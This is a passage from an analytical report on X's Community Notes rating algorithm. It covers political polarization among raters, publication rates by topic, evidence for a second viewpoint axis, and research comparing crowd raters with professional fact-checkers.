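The formula also has no term for the post. When raters on both sides reject an accurate note because they think the post needed no correction, the note's intercept falls. X has partly acknowledged this problem. Its model for delaying publication now uses ratings of other notes on the same post, since repeated "note not needed" ratings may be about the post itself. But the note intercept still combines judgements of the note with judgements of whether the post needed one, so it measures shared approval of adding this note to this post.

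Finally, fitting the model assumes that the observed ratings are representative of the missing ones. This is doubtful because of how volunteers find notes. Wojcik and colleagues found that most ratings came from people who came across a tweet while browsing, so followers of its author were more likely to rate the notes on it. They also cite earlier work in which contributors tended to rate content from the opposing side and skip content from their own.

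Note B shows how much this could matter. Suppose everyone who dislikes the note rates it, but only half of those who like it do. Approval among raters falls from 70% to 54% on each side, and the intercept falls to 0.54. If this happens only on the right, the intercept is 0.62 and the note gets a factor of −0.08, as if it leaned left. In both cases, nobody's opinion of the note has changed, and note B's ratings would not reveal the cause.

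## How strongly do raters split by political side?

Raters in the United States divide mainly into left and right, and that division explains a large part of their disagreement. The model does not require the viewpoint factor to be political, so raters might have divided instead over sarcasm or over how many sources a note should cite.

*Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022) found that in the Birdwatch pilot, the politics of the people involved predicted a contributor's judgement far better than the content of the tweet or note did. Contributors were more likely to challenge tweets from the opposing side and to approve notes by people on their own side.

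In the 2026 ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos cut prediction error by 18% by adding the viewpoint factor, which means that viewpoint explained about a third of the variation left over after leniency and popularity. In the larger June data, it explained 39%. Viewpoint therefore matters a great deal, but most of that variation has some other source.

### Matching the factor to politics

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, compared the factor with political positions estimated independently of the ratings. This preprint is an early version of their 2026 study in *Science Advances*. They began with X accounts that follow members of parliament. People tend to follow politicians they agree with, so a method called correspondence analysis can place politicians and followers on a map, with accounts that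 follow the same politicians close together. They then used an expert survey of political parties to interpret directions on the map, such as left to right. The comparison with notes covers 13 countries, including the United States, Japan, Brazil, France and Poland. Each country had at least 1,000 mapped accounts whose posts had attracted proposed notes.

X hides the raters' accounts, so these political positions are those of the people who wrote the posts. A note's factor usually indicates the politics of the person it corrects. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a negative factor, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members had a positive one. Among American accounts in general, left–right position predicted the sign of the factor with an AUC of 0.822, where 0.5 is chance. Across the 13 countries, the main dimension of each country's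 politics predicted the sign with an average AUC of 0.808, ranging from 0.729 in Israel to 0.850 in Poland. That dimension isn't always purely left–right. In Japan and Brazil, for example, the factor also follows attitudes to elites.

In another check, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared contributors' viewpoint factors with independent ratings of the political bias of the American news outlets they linked to, and found a correlation of 0.744. Contributors whose factor puts them on the left tend to cite left-leaning outlets, and they approve corrections of right-leaning accounts. One sentence in the preprint reverses the direction of that approval, but this would contradict the preprint's own formula and its labels for the two sides.

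The axis is so political partly because politics accounted for 65.2% of the posts with notes and 76.6% of the ratings. Sport, the next largest category, made up 6.3% of the posts. A rater's position in the model therefore depends mainly on their verdicts on political notes, and it may be a poor guide to how they would judge a note on a football transfer.

### Two camps or a continuum

A political axis could still hold a smooth range of opinion with most people near the middle. Andreou and Sirivianos tested for this with Sarle's bimodality coefficient, which for large samples is

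(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis.

The bimodality coefficient is calculated from a distribution's skewness (how lopsided it is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). A bell curve scores 0.33, and an even spread scores 0.56. Two equal groups score 1 if everyone in each group is at exactly the same point. By convention, a score above 0.555 is evidence of two peaks.

Across all 1.07 million raters, the coefficient was 0.378, which indicates a distribution with close to a single peak. It was 0.597 among the roughly 600,000 raters with at least 50 ratings, and 0.641 among those with more than 100. For notes, the coefficient also rose with the number of ratings, from 0.395 overall to 0.597 for notes with more than 100.

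Part of the single hump comes from the model's penalties, which make raters with few ratings look neutral. But frequent raters may also be more partisan than occasional ones, and comparing coefficients by activity level can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could separate them by refitting the model with only a dozen ratings from each frequent rater. If the hump reappeared, that would show that a lack of data is enough to produce it.

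A coefficient of 0.597 also does not by itself show that raters form two groups. Two equal bell-shaped groups with centres about four standard deviations apart would produce it, but so would a nearly even spread with slightly more people towards the ends. The plot of people with at least 50 ratings shows two lobes along the political axis, which suggests that active raters form two groups. How opinions are distributed among occasional raters remains unclear.

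A rater's distance from zero also matters. Raters at 0.05 and 0.80 are on the same side, but the model predicts that a note's politics will barely affect the first rater's response and strongly affect the second's. A rule that only counts raters on each side ignores this difference.

### From scams to immigration

The split depends heavily on the topic. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes into ten topics by keyword and measured how far each topic's notes lay from zero on the political axis, in either direction. A larger distance means raters divided more sharply.

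| Topic | Notes | Average distance from zero | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto | 4,183 | 0.253 | 22.2% |
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 0.267 | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 42,665 | 0.284 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine/Russia | 38,589 | 0.307 | 12.6% |
| Israel/Gaza | 100,619 | 0.403 | 6.3% |
| Guns | 11,640 | 0.431 | 11.3% |
| Covid and vaccines | 45,692 | 0.438 | 9.0% |
| Climate | 12,247 | 0.483 | 8.7% |
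| Elections | 127,544 | 0.495 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 26,955 | 0.530 | 6.7% |

A note about a scam was about four times as likely to be published as a note about immigration. Few people on either side defend a fake giveaway, whereas a correction about immigration usually helps one side's argument. Publication rates were generally lower for topics that split raters more by political side. The main exception is Israel/Gaza, which had the lowest publication rate but only a middling political split. Raters also divide over it along a second axis that is largely independent of left and right.

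Election notes show why the average distance is more useful than the average position. They were among the most divisive notes, but their average position was −0.002, almost exactly neutral, because notes that appealed to the left and notes that appealed to the right cancelled each other out.

The keywords matched only 21% of notes and skewed toward English-language political content. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found similar rates using their own keywords and only American notes. In their data, 6.0% of notes about presidential candidates and parties were published, compared with 5.5% of notes about Israel and Palestine and 11.7% of notes about Russia and Ukraine. The rate for notes about scams was even higher than in the table, at 39.0%.

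Publication rates differ just as widely between individual accounts. Among posts that had attracted proposed notes, about 3% of Elon Musk's had a note published, compared with fewer than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign. Parody, entertainment and conspiracy accounts had much higher rates.

We can't use these rates to determine which topics have the most accurate notes, because under bridging, divisive topics would have low publication rates even if every note about them were correct. Raters were not especially negative overall. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 59.5% of ratings were Helpful, yet only 12.0% of the notes that called a post misleading were published. The algorithm rejected 2.8% of these notes and left 85.2% undecided.

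### Why the two sides' posts fare differently

In the United States, right-leaning accounts wrote 58% of the posts that received a proposed note and 69% of the posts that received a published one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, among posts with proposed notes, 12.9% of those from right-leaning accounts received a published note, compared with 8.3% of those from left-leaning accounts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand reported an imbalance in the same direction in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes* (2025).

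Such a gap could come from partisan bias in judging notes, a real difference in how often each side's posts are misleading, or contributors checking one side's posts more closely.

Partisan judgement certainly exists. When most left-leaning raters approve a note and most right-leaning raters reject it, differences between the two sides' posts can't explain the split, because both groups have read the same note on the same post. The ratings don't show which group is mistaken. A one-sided crowd can't easily explain the 69%, because bridging is designed to stop either side from publishing a note alone. Contributors on the left and right also get about the same share of their American notes published, around 15%.

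Another possibility is that right-leaning accounts posted more claims that both sides recognised as misleading, so an even-handed system would correct those accounts more often. But the published notes could look the same if the two sides' posts were equally misleading and right-leaning raters were more willing than left-leaning raters to approve corrections of their own side. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a judgement of the posts that doesn't come from the raters.

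Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also note that deleted posts could distort their comparison. They could analyse only posts that were still online in March 2025, and authors are more likely to delete a post once it has a published note. If left-leaning users deleted corrected posts more often than right-leaning users did, the surviving posts would understate how often notes had corrected left-leaning users. The difference would have to be large to explain the whole gap between 8.3% and 12.9%. Left-leaning users would have to keep their corrected posts only about 61% as often as right-leaning users, assuming both sides deleted their other posts at the same rate.

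Notes tend to share their author's political leaning, so selection begins before anyone rates them. Andreou and Sirivianos compared the positions of almost two million notes with those of their authors. They found that 71.2% of the notes were on the author's side of zero, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and that the correlation between the two positions was 0.538. Few strong partisans regularly wrote notes that appealed to both sides. Only 9.4% had written at least three notes that averaged close to the centre.

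X users can request a note on a post they think needs one. Of the American posts they asked about, 58% came from left-leaning accounts, while contributors wrote notes mostly about posts from right-leaning accounts. The political balance therefore depends on who selects the posts, and neither group's choices are a neutral measure of which side misleads more.

Selection could explain the imbalance in proposed notes, but the right-leaning share rose again, from 58% to 69%, between proposal and publication. Selection could explain that rise only if contributors had also chosen weaker cases, or written weaker notes, when they corrected the left. The volunteers' archive can show that raters are partisan, but not how much of the imbalance in corrections is deserved. A better test would assign posts at random to politically balanced raters and have fact-checkers judge the same posts separately.

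### Corrections that never appear

Many sound corrections of political claims go unpublished. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, a report for ISD, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) reviewed the 25 most-rated notes about the 2024 American elections. They judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but only two notes were published, so readers never saw at least nine of the 11. The posts left without a note included false claims that the 2020 election was stolen.

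Watchdogs have found larger gaps in note coverage by starting from misleading posts. Fortune (2024) reported in October that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that tracks online speech, had examined 283 misleading posts about the American elections. Of these, 209 (74%) lacked accurate notes.

Two years later NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, looked at posts spreading false claims about the 2026 midterms. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that only 13 of the posts carried a note and 93.1% went uncorrected, which implies a sample of 188 or 189. One false claim was that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show identification. Musk's account had spread at least four of the claims, and none of those posts had a note. The 93.1% is a share of posts, although NewsGuard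 described it as a share of claims. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that posts spreading 23 of the 27 false claims went unflagged. Two different organisations chose the posts, so the rise from 74% to 93.1% doesn't show that Community Notes got worse.

Some posts have no published note because nobody proposed one, not because raters disagreed. Changing how the algorithm handles disagreement wouldn't help those posts. De la Fuente and her colleagues also examined 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which together had more than 111 million views. Only five had a published note, and half of the others had no proposed note. They also examined 50 posts with false claims about the identity of the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024. Just over 20% had a published note, and about two thirds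 of all 50 had no proposed note.

By contrast, contributors wrote plenty of notes about the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a viral rumour that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in one batch. Contributors proposed fifty notes debunking it, but none was published. DiResta attributes this to raters' failure to agree on verifiable facts. The number of competing notes may also have meant that each received fewer ratings.

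de la Fuente and colleagues found that notes that appeared on political posts did so sooner than those on other posts, with a median delay of 13.2 hours against 16.8. This comparison excludes notes that never appeared, so it can't measure the main harm of political disagreement, which is that it keeps some notes from appearing.

This problem is likely to grow around elections, when more posts concern issues that divide the camps. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti presented this as a risk in their 2025 preprint. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, the 2026 version found that the system systematically under-moderates polarising content around recent elections. X could publish more of these contested notes by lowering the required score or changing the model's penalties, so the number that stay hidden is partly the company's choice.

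One argument for hiding notes that one side rejects is that an accurate correction and an inaccurate attack can have exactly the same ratings if the right rejects both, so a looser rule would publish both. Publishing all 25 election notes in the sample would have shown readers 11 that the analysts judged accurate, necessary and up to standard, along with 14 that they did not.

A wrong note can do damage even if it is never published. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note claiming that an MSNBC video of large crowds in Boston dated from 2017. The video was of that October's No Kings protest. The note was never approved, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a tweet that is no longer up. If X had published the note, everyone who saw the video could have seen the false correction beneath it.

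De la Fuente and her colleagues also suggest that people across the political spectrum appear to trust Community Notes, and that this trust might fall if notes appeared more often on divisive claims. They did not test this. X could do so by showing contested notes to a random group of users and tracking whether those users trusted later notes less.

Contested notes may also be more likely to be published when they cite evidence that the other side accepts. In the United States, 21.3% of notes that cited professional fact-checkers were published, compared with about 15% of all notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the rate for notes citing fact-checkers was 26.9% when the note's author leaned right and 17.6% when the author leaned left. Left-leaning contributors cite fact-checkers more often, so a right-leaning author who cites one may be offering opponents a source they already trust.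 But fact-checkers may also choose claims with unusually clear evidence, in which case notes about those claims would be published more often whatever they cited.

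## Is the disagreement only about left and right?

Two raters with the same politics can still disagree about a note on vaccines because one trusts the health agency it cites and the other doesn't. X's model places each person on only one axis, so it can't record that difference. Andreou and Sirivianos tested a second axis and found that it helps, but it is much less certain what that axis measures.

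In the pilot data, which had 7,088 usable notes, adding a second factor reduced error on held-out ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. Wojcik and colleagues still expected to add more factors as the programme grew. The programme now has hundreds of times as many notes, but every model in X's system still places viewpoints on a single line.

### Predicting hidden ratings

Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the model to the July 2026 data four times, with zero, one, two and three viewpoint factors. Each time they hid the same 2% of ratings, fitted the model to the rest, and checked its predictions against the hidden ratings. Every rater and note still had other ratings in the data, so the test measures how well the model predicts missing ratings from existing raters, not how well it predicts ratings from new ones.

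| Viewpoint factors | Typical error on hidden ratings | Improvement (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | – |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 0.0687 |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 0.0185 |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 0.0008 |

The second factor improves predictions by about a quarter as much as the first. It raises the share of variation that viewpoint explains from about one-third to about 41%. Adding a third factor raises it by only 0.3 percentage points, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

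The second factor produced a gain in all five random splits, ranging from 0.015 to 0.030, and a gain of 0.0152 on the much larger June data. The two-factor model reached its limit of 400 fitting rounds before it had converged, so further fitting could increase the second factor's gain and reduce the third's. The evidence against a third axis is weaker because it comes only from the July data.

### Why the size of the second axis proves nothing

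In the June fit, the political axis accounted for 57.4% of the spread in notes' positions and the second axis for 42.6%. A model can produce such a split from noise, so the split alone is not strong evidence for two disagreements of similar importance.

Andreou and Sirivianos showed this by keeping each rater's list of notes but shuffling the verdicts at random among all the pairs of raters and notes, which left no viewpoints to find. The two-factor model still split the spread about 50/50. Fitting the model means finding positions that reduce the error on the ratings it is given, and in any finite set of ratings some people will agree by chance. Both factors fit these chance agreements, and nothing in the shuffled ratings makes one factor fit more of them than the other.

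Testing on hidden ratings reveals the problem, because coincidences in one set of ratings don't recur in another. On the scrambled data, the two-factor model predicted hidden ratings slightly worse than a model with no factors, by 0.0002. The shares are similarly misleading in the real July data. With three factors, they were 36.1%, 33.0% and 30.9%, although the third factor barely improved predictions.

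The same caution applies to a much larger fit by Chuai and colleagues, who gave each rater and note 200 factors and removed the penalties on large values. Their model reproduced the observed ratings with an F1 score of 0.962, where 1 is perfect. But it had about 156 million adjustable values for 34.6 million ratings, so it could have memorised many of them. The researchers wanted a detailed measure of how similarly two people rate, and did not test the model on hidden ratings. Their result therefore doesn't show that raters disagree in 200 ways, or even in three.

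### Carrying a viewpoint to a new topic

A factor can improve predictions without representing a viewpoint. It might only distinguish notes by subject, or separate contested notes from uncontested ones. Andreou and Sirivianos designed a transfer test to rule out these explanations:

1. They took the notes that their keywords had sorted into ten topics and removed two topics, Covid and vaccines, and Ukraine and Russia. These lay furthest out on the second axis.
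2. They fitted the two-factor model to 45.9 million ratings on the other eight topics, then froze the raters' positions.
3. For each removed topic, they used a random half of its ratings to place the notes, and predicted the other half.

Suppose Maya and Tom have the same political position but lie at opposite ends of the second axis, based on how they rated notes about climate and guns. In half of the ratings of a new vaccine note, people near Maya approve of it and people near Tom reject it. The model then predicts that Maya will approve and Tom won't, even though it didn't use their ratings of vaccine notes to place them.

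| Removed topic | Error with no axis | With one axis | With two axes | Gain from second axis | Gain after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 | 0.064 | −0.007 |
| Ukraine/Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 | 0.070 | −0.006 |

The last column is a control in which Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the second-axis positions among the raters, so that Maya might receive Tom's, and placed the notes again. Predictions became slightly worse, so the gain depends on knowing which rater holds which position. An extra number per note isn't enough to produce it. Knowing that a note concerns vaccines, or that people argue about it, would not let the model predict whether Maya or Tom will approve. On both topics, the second axis reduced the error more than the first, which reduced it by 0.049 and 0.031.

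However, the separation between topics was incomplete. The keyword search assigned each note to the first topic it matched on an ordered list, and elections came before Covid and Ukraine. A note about Ukraine that mentioned a president was therefore filed under elections and stayed in the training data. The raters' positions were likely learned with some exposure to the removed topics, although Andreou and Sirivianos describe them as learned with none. They could measure the effect of this exposure by repeating the test with every note that contains a Covid or Ukraine keyword removed from the training data.

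### Is the second axis trust in institutions?

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics. Their main evidence is where topics fall on it. Notes on Ukraine and Covid had average positions of −0.195 and −0.194, while notes on immigration and crypto were close to zero, at −0.025 and −0.024. Immigration is the most politically divisive of the ten topics, so the second axis doesn't simply measure how heated a topic is. Arguments about vaccines and Ukraine are often also about whether to believe scientists, governments and the press.

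They offer two further reasons. Contributors tend to write notes that match their own position on the second axis, with a correlation of 0.358. And Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X's single factor partly follows attitudes to elites in some countries, as we would expect if the model were combining two disagreements into one number.

But any lasting viewpoint, whatever it was about, would produce a positive correlation between authors and their notes. The correlation may also be inflated because people tend to write and rate notes on the same subjects. The attitudes to elites were those of people whose posts drew notes, not of raters. Nobody asked the raters whether they trust institutions.

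The way notes spread out within each topic also leaves room for doubt that the second axis measures trust in institutions. Andreou and Sirivianos measured the direction of this spread, where 0° means that a topic's notes differ only politically and 90° means that they differ only along the second axis. The angle was 43° for Ukraine and 49° for Israel/Gaza, but only 21° for Covid and vaccines. If the axis measured trust in institutions, vaccine notes should be among those that spread furthest along it. The two foreign wars had the largest angles, which would fit an axis about foreign policy at least as well.

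The transfer test is good evidence that a second kind of viewpoint exists, but it doesn't identify that viewpoint as trust, because the second axis it found may not be the same as the one in the main fit. The test's second axis correlated weakly with both the main fit's second axis (0.26) and the political axis (−0.26). Leaving out two topics and using fewer ratings could have weakened the match with the main fit. The two axes in the transfer fit were also almost equal in size, so their directions were poorly determined. A different rotation could divide the gain differently between them, although the total gain, 0.113 for Covid and 0.101 for Ukraine, would stay the same.

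### Other explanations

Some traits that have little to do with trust, such as leniency, would also carry over from one topic to another. Among raters with at least 50 ratings, position on the second axis had a correlation of −0.23 with the rater intercept, so the model may not have fully separated that position from leniency.

Another is how partisan someone is, regardless of side. Suppose moderates approve a cautiously worded note while strong partisans on the left and the right both reject it. A single axis can't represent this pattern, because predicted approval must rise or fall steadily from one end to the other. A second axis can, by putting partisans of both kinds at one end and moderates at the other. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in simulated votes. When small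 factions from two rival parties voted together against both majorities, models that multiply positions, as X's does, spread the legislators widely along a second axis.

In the note ratings, raters' second-axis positions had a correlation of 0.26 with the square of their political positions, a value that is large for partisans on either side. Squared political position and leniency together explained 9.6% of the variation in second-axis positions. They may explain a larger share of the real differences between raters, because the estimated positions contain noise that no trait could explain.

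The number of axes can also depend on the form of the model. Lee and colleagues used votes from the 118th US House to compare a multiplying model with one based on the distance between legislators and bills. The second axis was substantial in the distance model but minor in the multiplying model, yet both predicted votes about equally well. Andreou and Sirivianos used only the multiplying form.

Region and language may also contribute. X assigns some raters to groups by region, country or language, and these groups explained 7.1% of the variation on the second axis, compared with 3.9% on the political axis. Notes in Greek script averaged 0.458 from zero on the second axis, compared with 0.307 for all notes. Greek contributors may trust institutions more or less than others do, but a language community may also share rating habits or see different posts.

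A second axis could also reflect differences in how attentive raters are. Goyal and colleagues keep a single viewpoint axis but multiply each note's quality by the rater's responsiveness to it. A two-factor model also multiplies a number for the rater by a number for the note, so its second axis could capture the same differences. Researchers could check this by adding a second viewpoint axis to Goyal and colleagues' model and measuring how much it still improves predictions.

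Surveying contributors would test the trust interpretation more directly. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) uses survey answers to place 1.14 million people on four dimensions, with anti-elite sentiment measured separately from economic left–right views. If contributors answered similar questions and shared their rating histories, researchers could compare their measured trust with their positions on the second axis.

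### The publication gap

Whatever the second axis measures, it is closely related to which notes X publishes. Andreou and Sirivianos took the 20% of notes that divided raters least by politics and sorted them into five equal groups by distance from zero on the second axis. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, X had published 71.5% of the group closest to zero and 11.7% of the group farthest from it.

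| Minimum ratings per note | Published, least divisive on second axis | Published, most divisive on second axis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 63.1% | 6.1% |
| 50 | 71.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 71.5% | 11.7% |

The minimum number of ratings matters because notes that divide raters along the second axis attract fewer ratings, and notes with few ratings are rarely published. The gap is 17-fold without a minimum and about sixfold among notes with at least 100 ratings. Even the sixfold comparison isn't entirely fair, because publication brings in more ratings, so some notes may have passed 100 only because X had published them.

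Political division is still the greater obstacle. X published only 0.45% of notes that split raters by politics but not along the second axis.

### Why adding an axis would not publish these notes

It would be natural to conclude that X's one-axis model wrongly holds these notes back and that a two-axis model would release them. But X's rule depends on the note intercept, which is low in both models. From the least to the most divisive group, the average intercept fell from 0.793 to 0.581 with one axis and from 0.801 to 0.563 with two. (These values are on a different scale from X's own, so they can't be compared with its threshold of 0.40.)

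To see why, suppose that the second axis measures trust and that raters form four equal groups. Left and right raters are at −1 and +1 on the first axis, and sceptical and trusting raters are at −1 and +1 on the second. The global mean is 0.2, and there are no penalties.

| | Who approves | One-axis fit | Two-axis fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note D | All trusting raters, no sceptical ones | Intercept 0.30, factor 0 | Intercept 0.30, factors 0 and 0.5 |
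| Note E | Half of every group | Intercept 0.30, factor 0 | Intercept 0.30, factors 0 and 0 |
| Note F | Everyone on the left, nobody on the right | Intercept 0.30, factor −0.5 | Intercept 0.30, factors −0.5 and 0 |

The one-axis model can't distinguish note D from note E, because both look like politically neutral notes that half the crowd dislikes. The two-axis model shows that one group fully supports note D, but it attributes that support to viewpoint and leaves the note's intercept at 0.30, below the threshold.

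A second axis could even make publication harder. If trusting raters outnumbered sceptical ones by four to one, 80% of the left and 80% of the right would approve note D. The one-axis model would give the note an intercept of 0.60, high enough for publication. The two-axis model would still give it 0.30 if zero on the second axis were midway between the trusting and sceptical ends.

### Agreement on both axes or on either

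To publish notes like D, X would have to change its rule as well as its model. One option is to judge a note by its lowest approval in any group, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls max-min agreement. Suppose a note needs approval from at least half of the raters at each end of an axis. If this must hold on both axes, only note E passes, because sceptical raters all reject D and raters on the right reject F. If one axis is enough, D, E and F all pass.

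Requiring agreement on both axes would be stricter than the present rule and could hide more notes about vaccines. Accepting agreement on either axis would publish note F, the kind of one-sided note that bridging is meant to stop. X could instead require agreement only on the political axis, which would publish D but not F. But the ratings don't show whether D is a sound note that sceptical raters reject because of its source, or a weak one that trusting raters accept because of its source. Andreou and Sirivianos leave the choice open and acknowledge that some unpublished notes may simply be less helpful.

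Any of these rules would also have to define the two ends. The left and right form fairly distinct camps among active raters, but the second axis is a continuum, with a bimodality coefficient of only 0.360 among raters with at least 50 ratings. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) proves that ratings alone can't determine where zero lies on any axis, however many axes the model has. The choice of zero can therefore affect which notes count as barely dividing raters.

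Gamba and colleagues point out that this problem is smaller for notes with high approval from both sides. Such notes must have high quality and a small viewpoint factor, so moving the zero point hardly changes their scores. For more divisive notes, they suggest using outside information, such as examples that experts have labelled. That would anchor the scores to the experts' perspective, which some raters at the far end of a trust axis might reject.

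## Do experts and lay raters disagree, and about what?

Experts and lay raters often disagree, and a typical layperson is a poor substitute for a professional fact-checker. Averaging several lay judgements removes much of the gap, and the average of ten or twenty can come close to a professional's judgement. The evidence is less favourable for new stories.

X's archive doesn't record raters' expertise, so the evidence comes from studies in which experts and laypeople judged the same items. Most items were news articles, so participants judged a claim itself, whereas a note rater judges someone else's correction of a claim.

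### How many laypeople match a fact-checker?

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) started with articles that Facebook had picked out as popular, potentially misleading, or about civic and health topics. They kept those with a factual claim in the headline or opening lines and drew 207 at random. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article. The crowd was 1,128 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each judged 20 articles, taking about 36 seconds per article. Half saw only the headline and opening lines, and the other half also saw the publisher's name.

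The fact-checkers often disagreed. All three gave the same verdict on 49.3% of the articles, two agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on the other 8.7%. Their numerical accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the rest. The researchers discussed the first 20 articles with the fact-checkers and found that the disagreements came from reasoned differences of judgement rather than carelessness.

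Allen and colleagues then compared the average score of politically balanced lay groups with the fact-checkers' average. With eight raters who saw the publisher, or 12 who didn't, the correlation was no longer significantly below 0.62. With 22 raters who saw the publisher, it reached 0.66, significantly above 0.62.

This comparison favors the crowd because the average of three fact-checkers, whose individual quirks partly cancel out, is easier to predict than one fact-checker's scores. If the three correlate with each other at 0.62, a crowd that correlates with their average at 0.66 would correlate with a typical fact-checker at only about 0.57. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) pointed out this problem in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* and found that the crowd did slightly worse than a single fact-checker when compared on equal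 terms. That is still a good result for people who spent 36 seconds on each article, but it applies only to the crowd's average, because individual participants often misjudged headlines.

### Stories that have only just appeared

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, got a less favourable result. They selected 135 popular new articles from low-quality news sources, some left-leaning, some right-leaning and some with no clear slant. Professional fact-checkers and about 90 ordinary Americans judged each article within 72 hours of its publication. The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as the correct answer.

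A single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the others on 72.8% of the articles. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) reports that randomly chosen and politically balanced crowds stayed below 63%. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining lay judgements reached 68%, on articles for which the professional benchmark was 69.4%.

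Sanderson and Tucker identify three main differences from the Facebook study that could explain the gap. First, Facebook's selection of articles included mainstream news, which laypeople judge better than news from low-quality sources, according to the pair's unpublished research. Second, many of Facebook's articles were months or years old, and the truth about them was well established. When an article is less than three days old, there may be no fact-check or follow-up report to find. Third, Godel and colleagues gave raters the full article, while raters in the Facebook study saw only the headline and opening lines.

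Resnick and colleagues' data help separate the effects of these differences, because they collected new judgements on articles from both studies, weeks to months after publication. On 98 articles from the low-quality sources, a group of 19 or more laypeople predicted a journalist's ratings better than a group of three other journalists did. These laypeople could also read the full articles. A crowd can therefore judge full articles from unreliable outlets well, so timing is the more likely explanation. But these raters had also passed a knowledge quiz, and some had searched for evidence. Chance may have contributed too, since an accuracy of 65% on 135 articles has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

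If timing is the main cause, it is a concern for Community Notes, because a correction there is most useful in the first hours, when raters have to judge it with little other evidence.

### Effort and knowledge

A crowd can rate articles poorly because its members don't look anything up or because they know too little. Resnick and colleagues tested the effect of effort by randomly assigning Mechanical Turk workers to three groups. One group only read each article before rating how misleading it was. A second group first searched for evidence and submitted the best link they found. A third group reviewed links submitted by the second, including the most popular ones among liberals, moderates and conservatives.

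The experiment covered 368 articles. For each article and task, the researchers collected ratings from 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives. Four journalists searched for evidence and rated the same articles. The researchers then calculated how many laypeople it took to predict a journalist's ratings as well as one, two or three other journalists could.

| | Read the article only | Searched for evidence | Reviewed others' links |
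|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople equal to one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Laypeople equal to two journalists | more than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Laypeople equal to three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |
| Agreement among lay raters | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between liberal and conservative averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Searching more than halved the number of laypeople needed to replace one journalist. However, only 28% of the people assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those assigned only to read, so some of this gain may have come from the remaining searchers being more diligent from the start.

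People who reviewed the same links agreed with each other more than the searchers did, but their average was further from the journalists' ratings. Resnick and colleagues explain this by describing a judgement as

truth + group offset + rater noise.

The group offset is an error that a whole pool of raters shares, and the noise is what varies from person to person. Averaging more people shrinks the noise but leaves the offset. As a crowd grows, its correlation with a journalist approaches

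(correlation of one lay rater with a journalist) / √(agreement among lay raters).

Calculated from the study's figures, this limit is about 0.71 for people who only read the article, 0.77 for those who searched and 0.73 for those who reviewed links. Shared links made individual judgements more consistent, but probably also led people to make the same mistakes.

Everyone who rates a note sees the same source, as when raters review shared links. If that source is misleading, raters on the left and right may both accept it, and their agreement would make the note look more reliable than it is. X's files don't show which raters looked for other evidence.

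Knowledge seems to matter less than effort once a crowd is large enough. In Allen and colleagues' study, people with more political knowledge agreed more with the fact-checkers, whichever party they preferred. But 26 knowledgeable people did not do significantly better than 26 with mixed knowledge, although choosing knowledgeable raters roughly halved the number needed to match the agreement between fact-checkers. General political knowledge therefore seems mainly to reduce noise. Neither this study nor Godel and colleagues' tested specialist knowledge, such as training in epidemiology.

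How closely lay raters match experts depends partly on the lay raters' politics. Resnick and colleagues found that, after searching for evidence, about two liberals were equivalent to one journalist, while it took five or six conservatives. They could not tell whether the liberals were better judges or shared the journalists' political bias, because their only measure of accuracy was the journalists' own judgments.

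### What journalists and scientists look for

Experts can also disagree because they apply different criteria. Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, asked three climate scientists and three journalists who were not science reporters to rate the credibility of 50 popular articles about climate and the environment. The lay raters were 49 students, recruited through journalism and media schools, and 26 freelancers.

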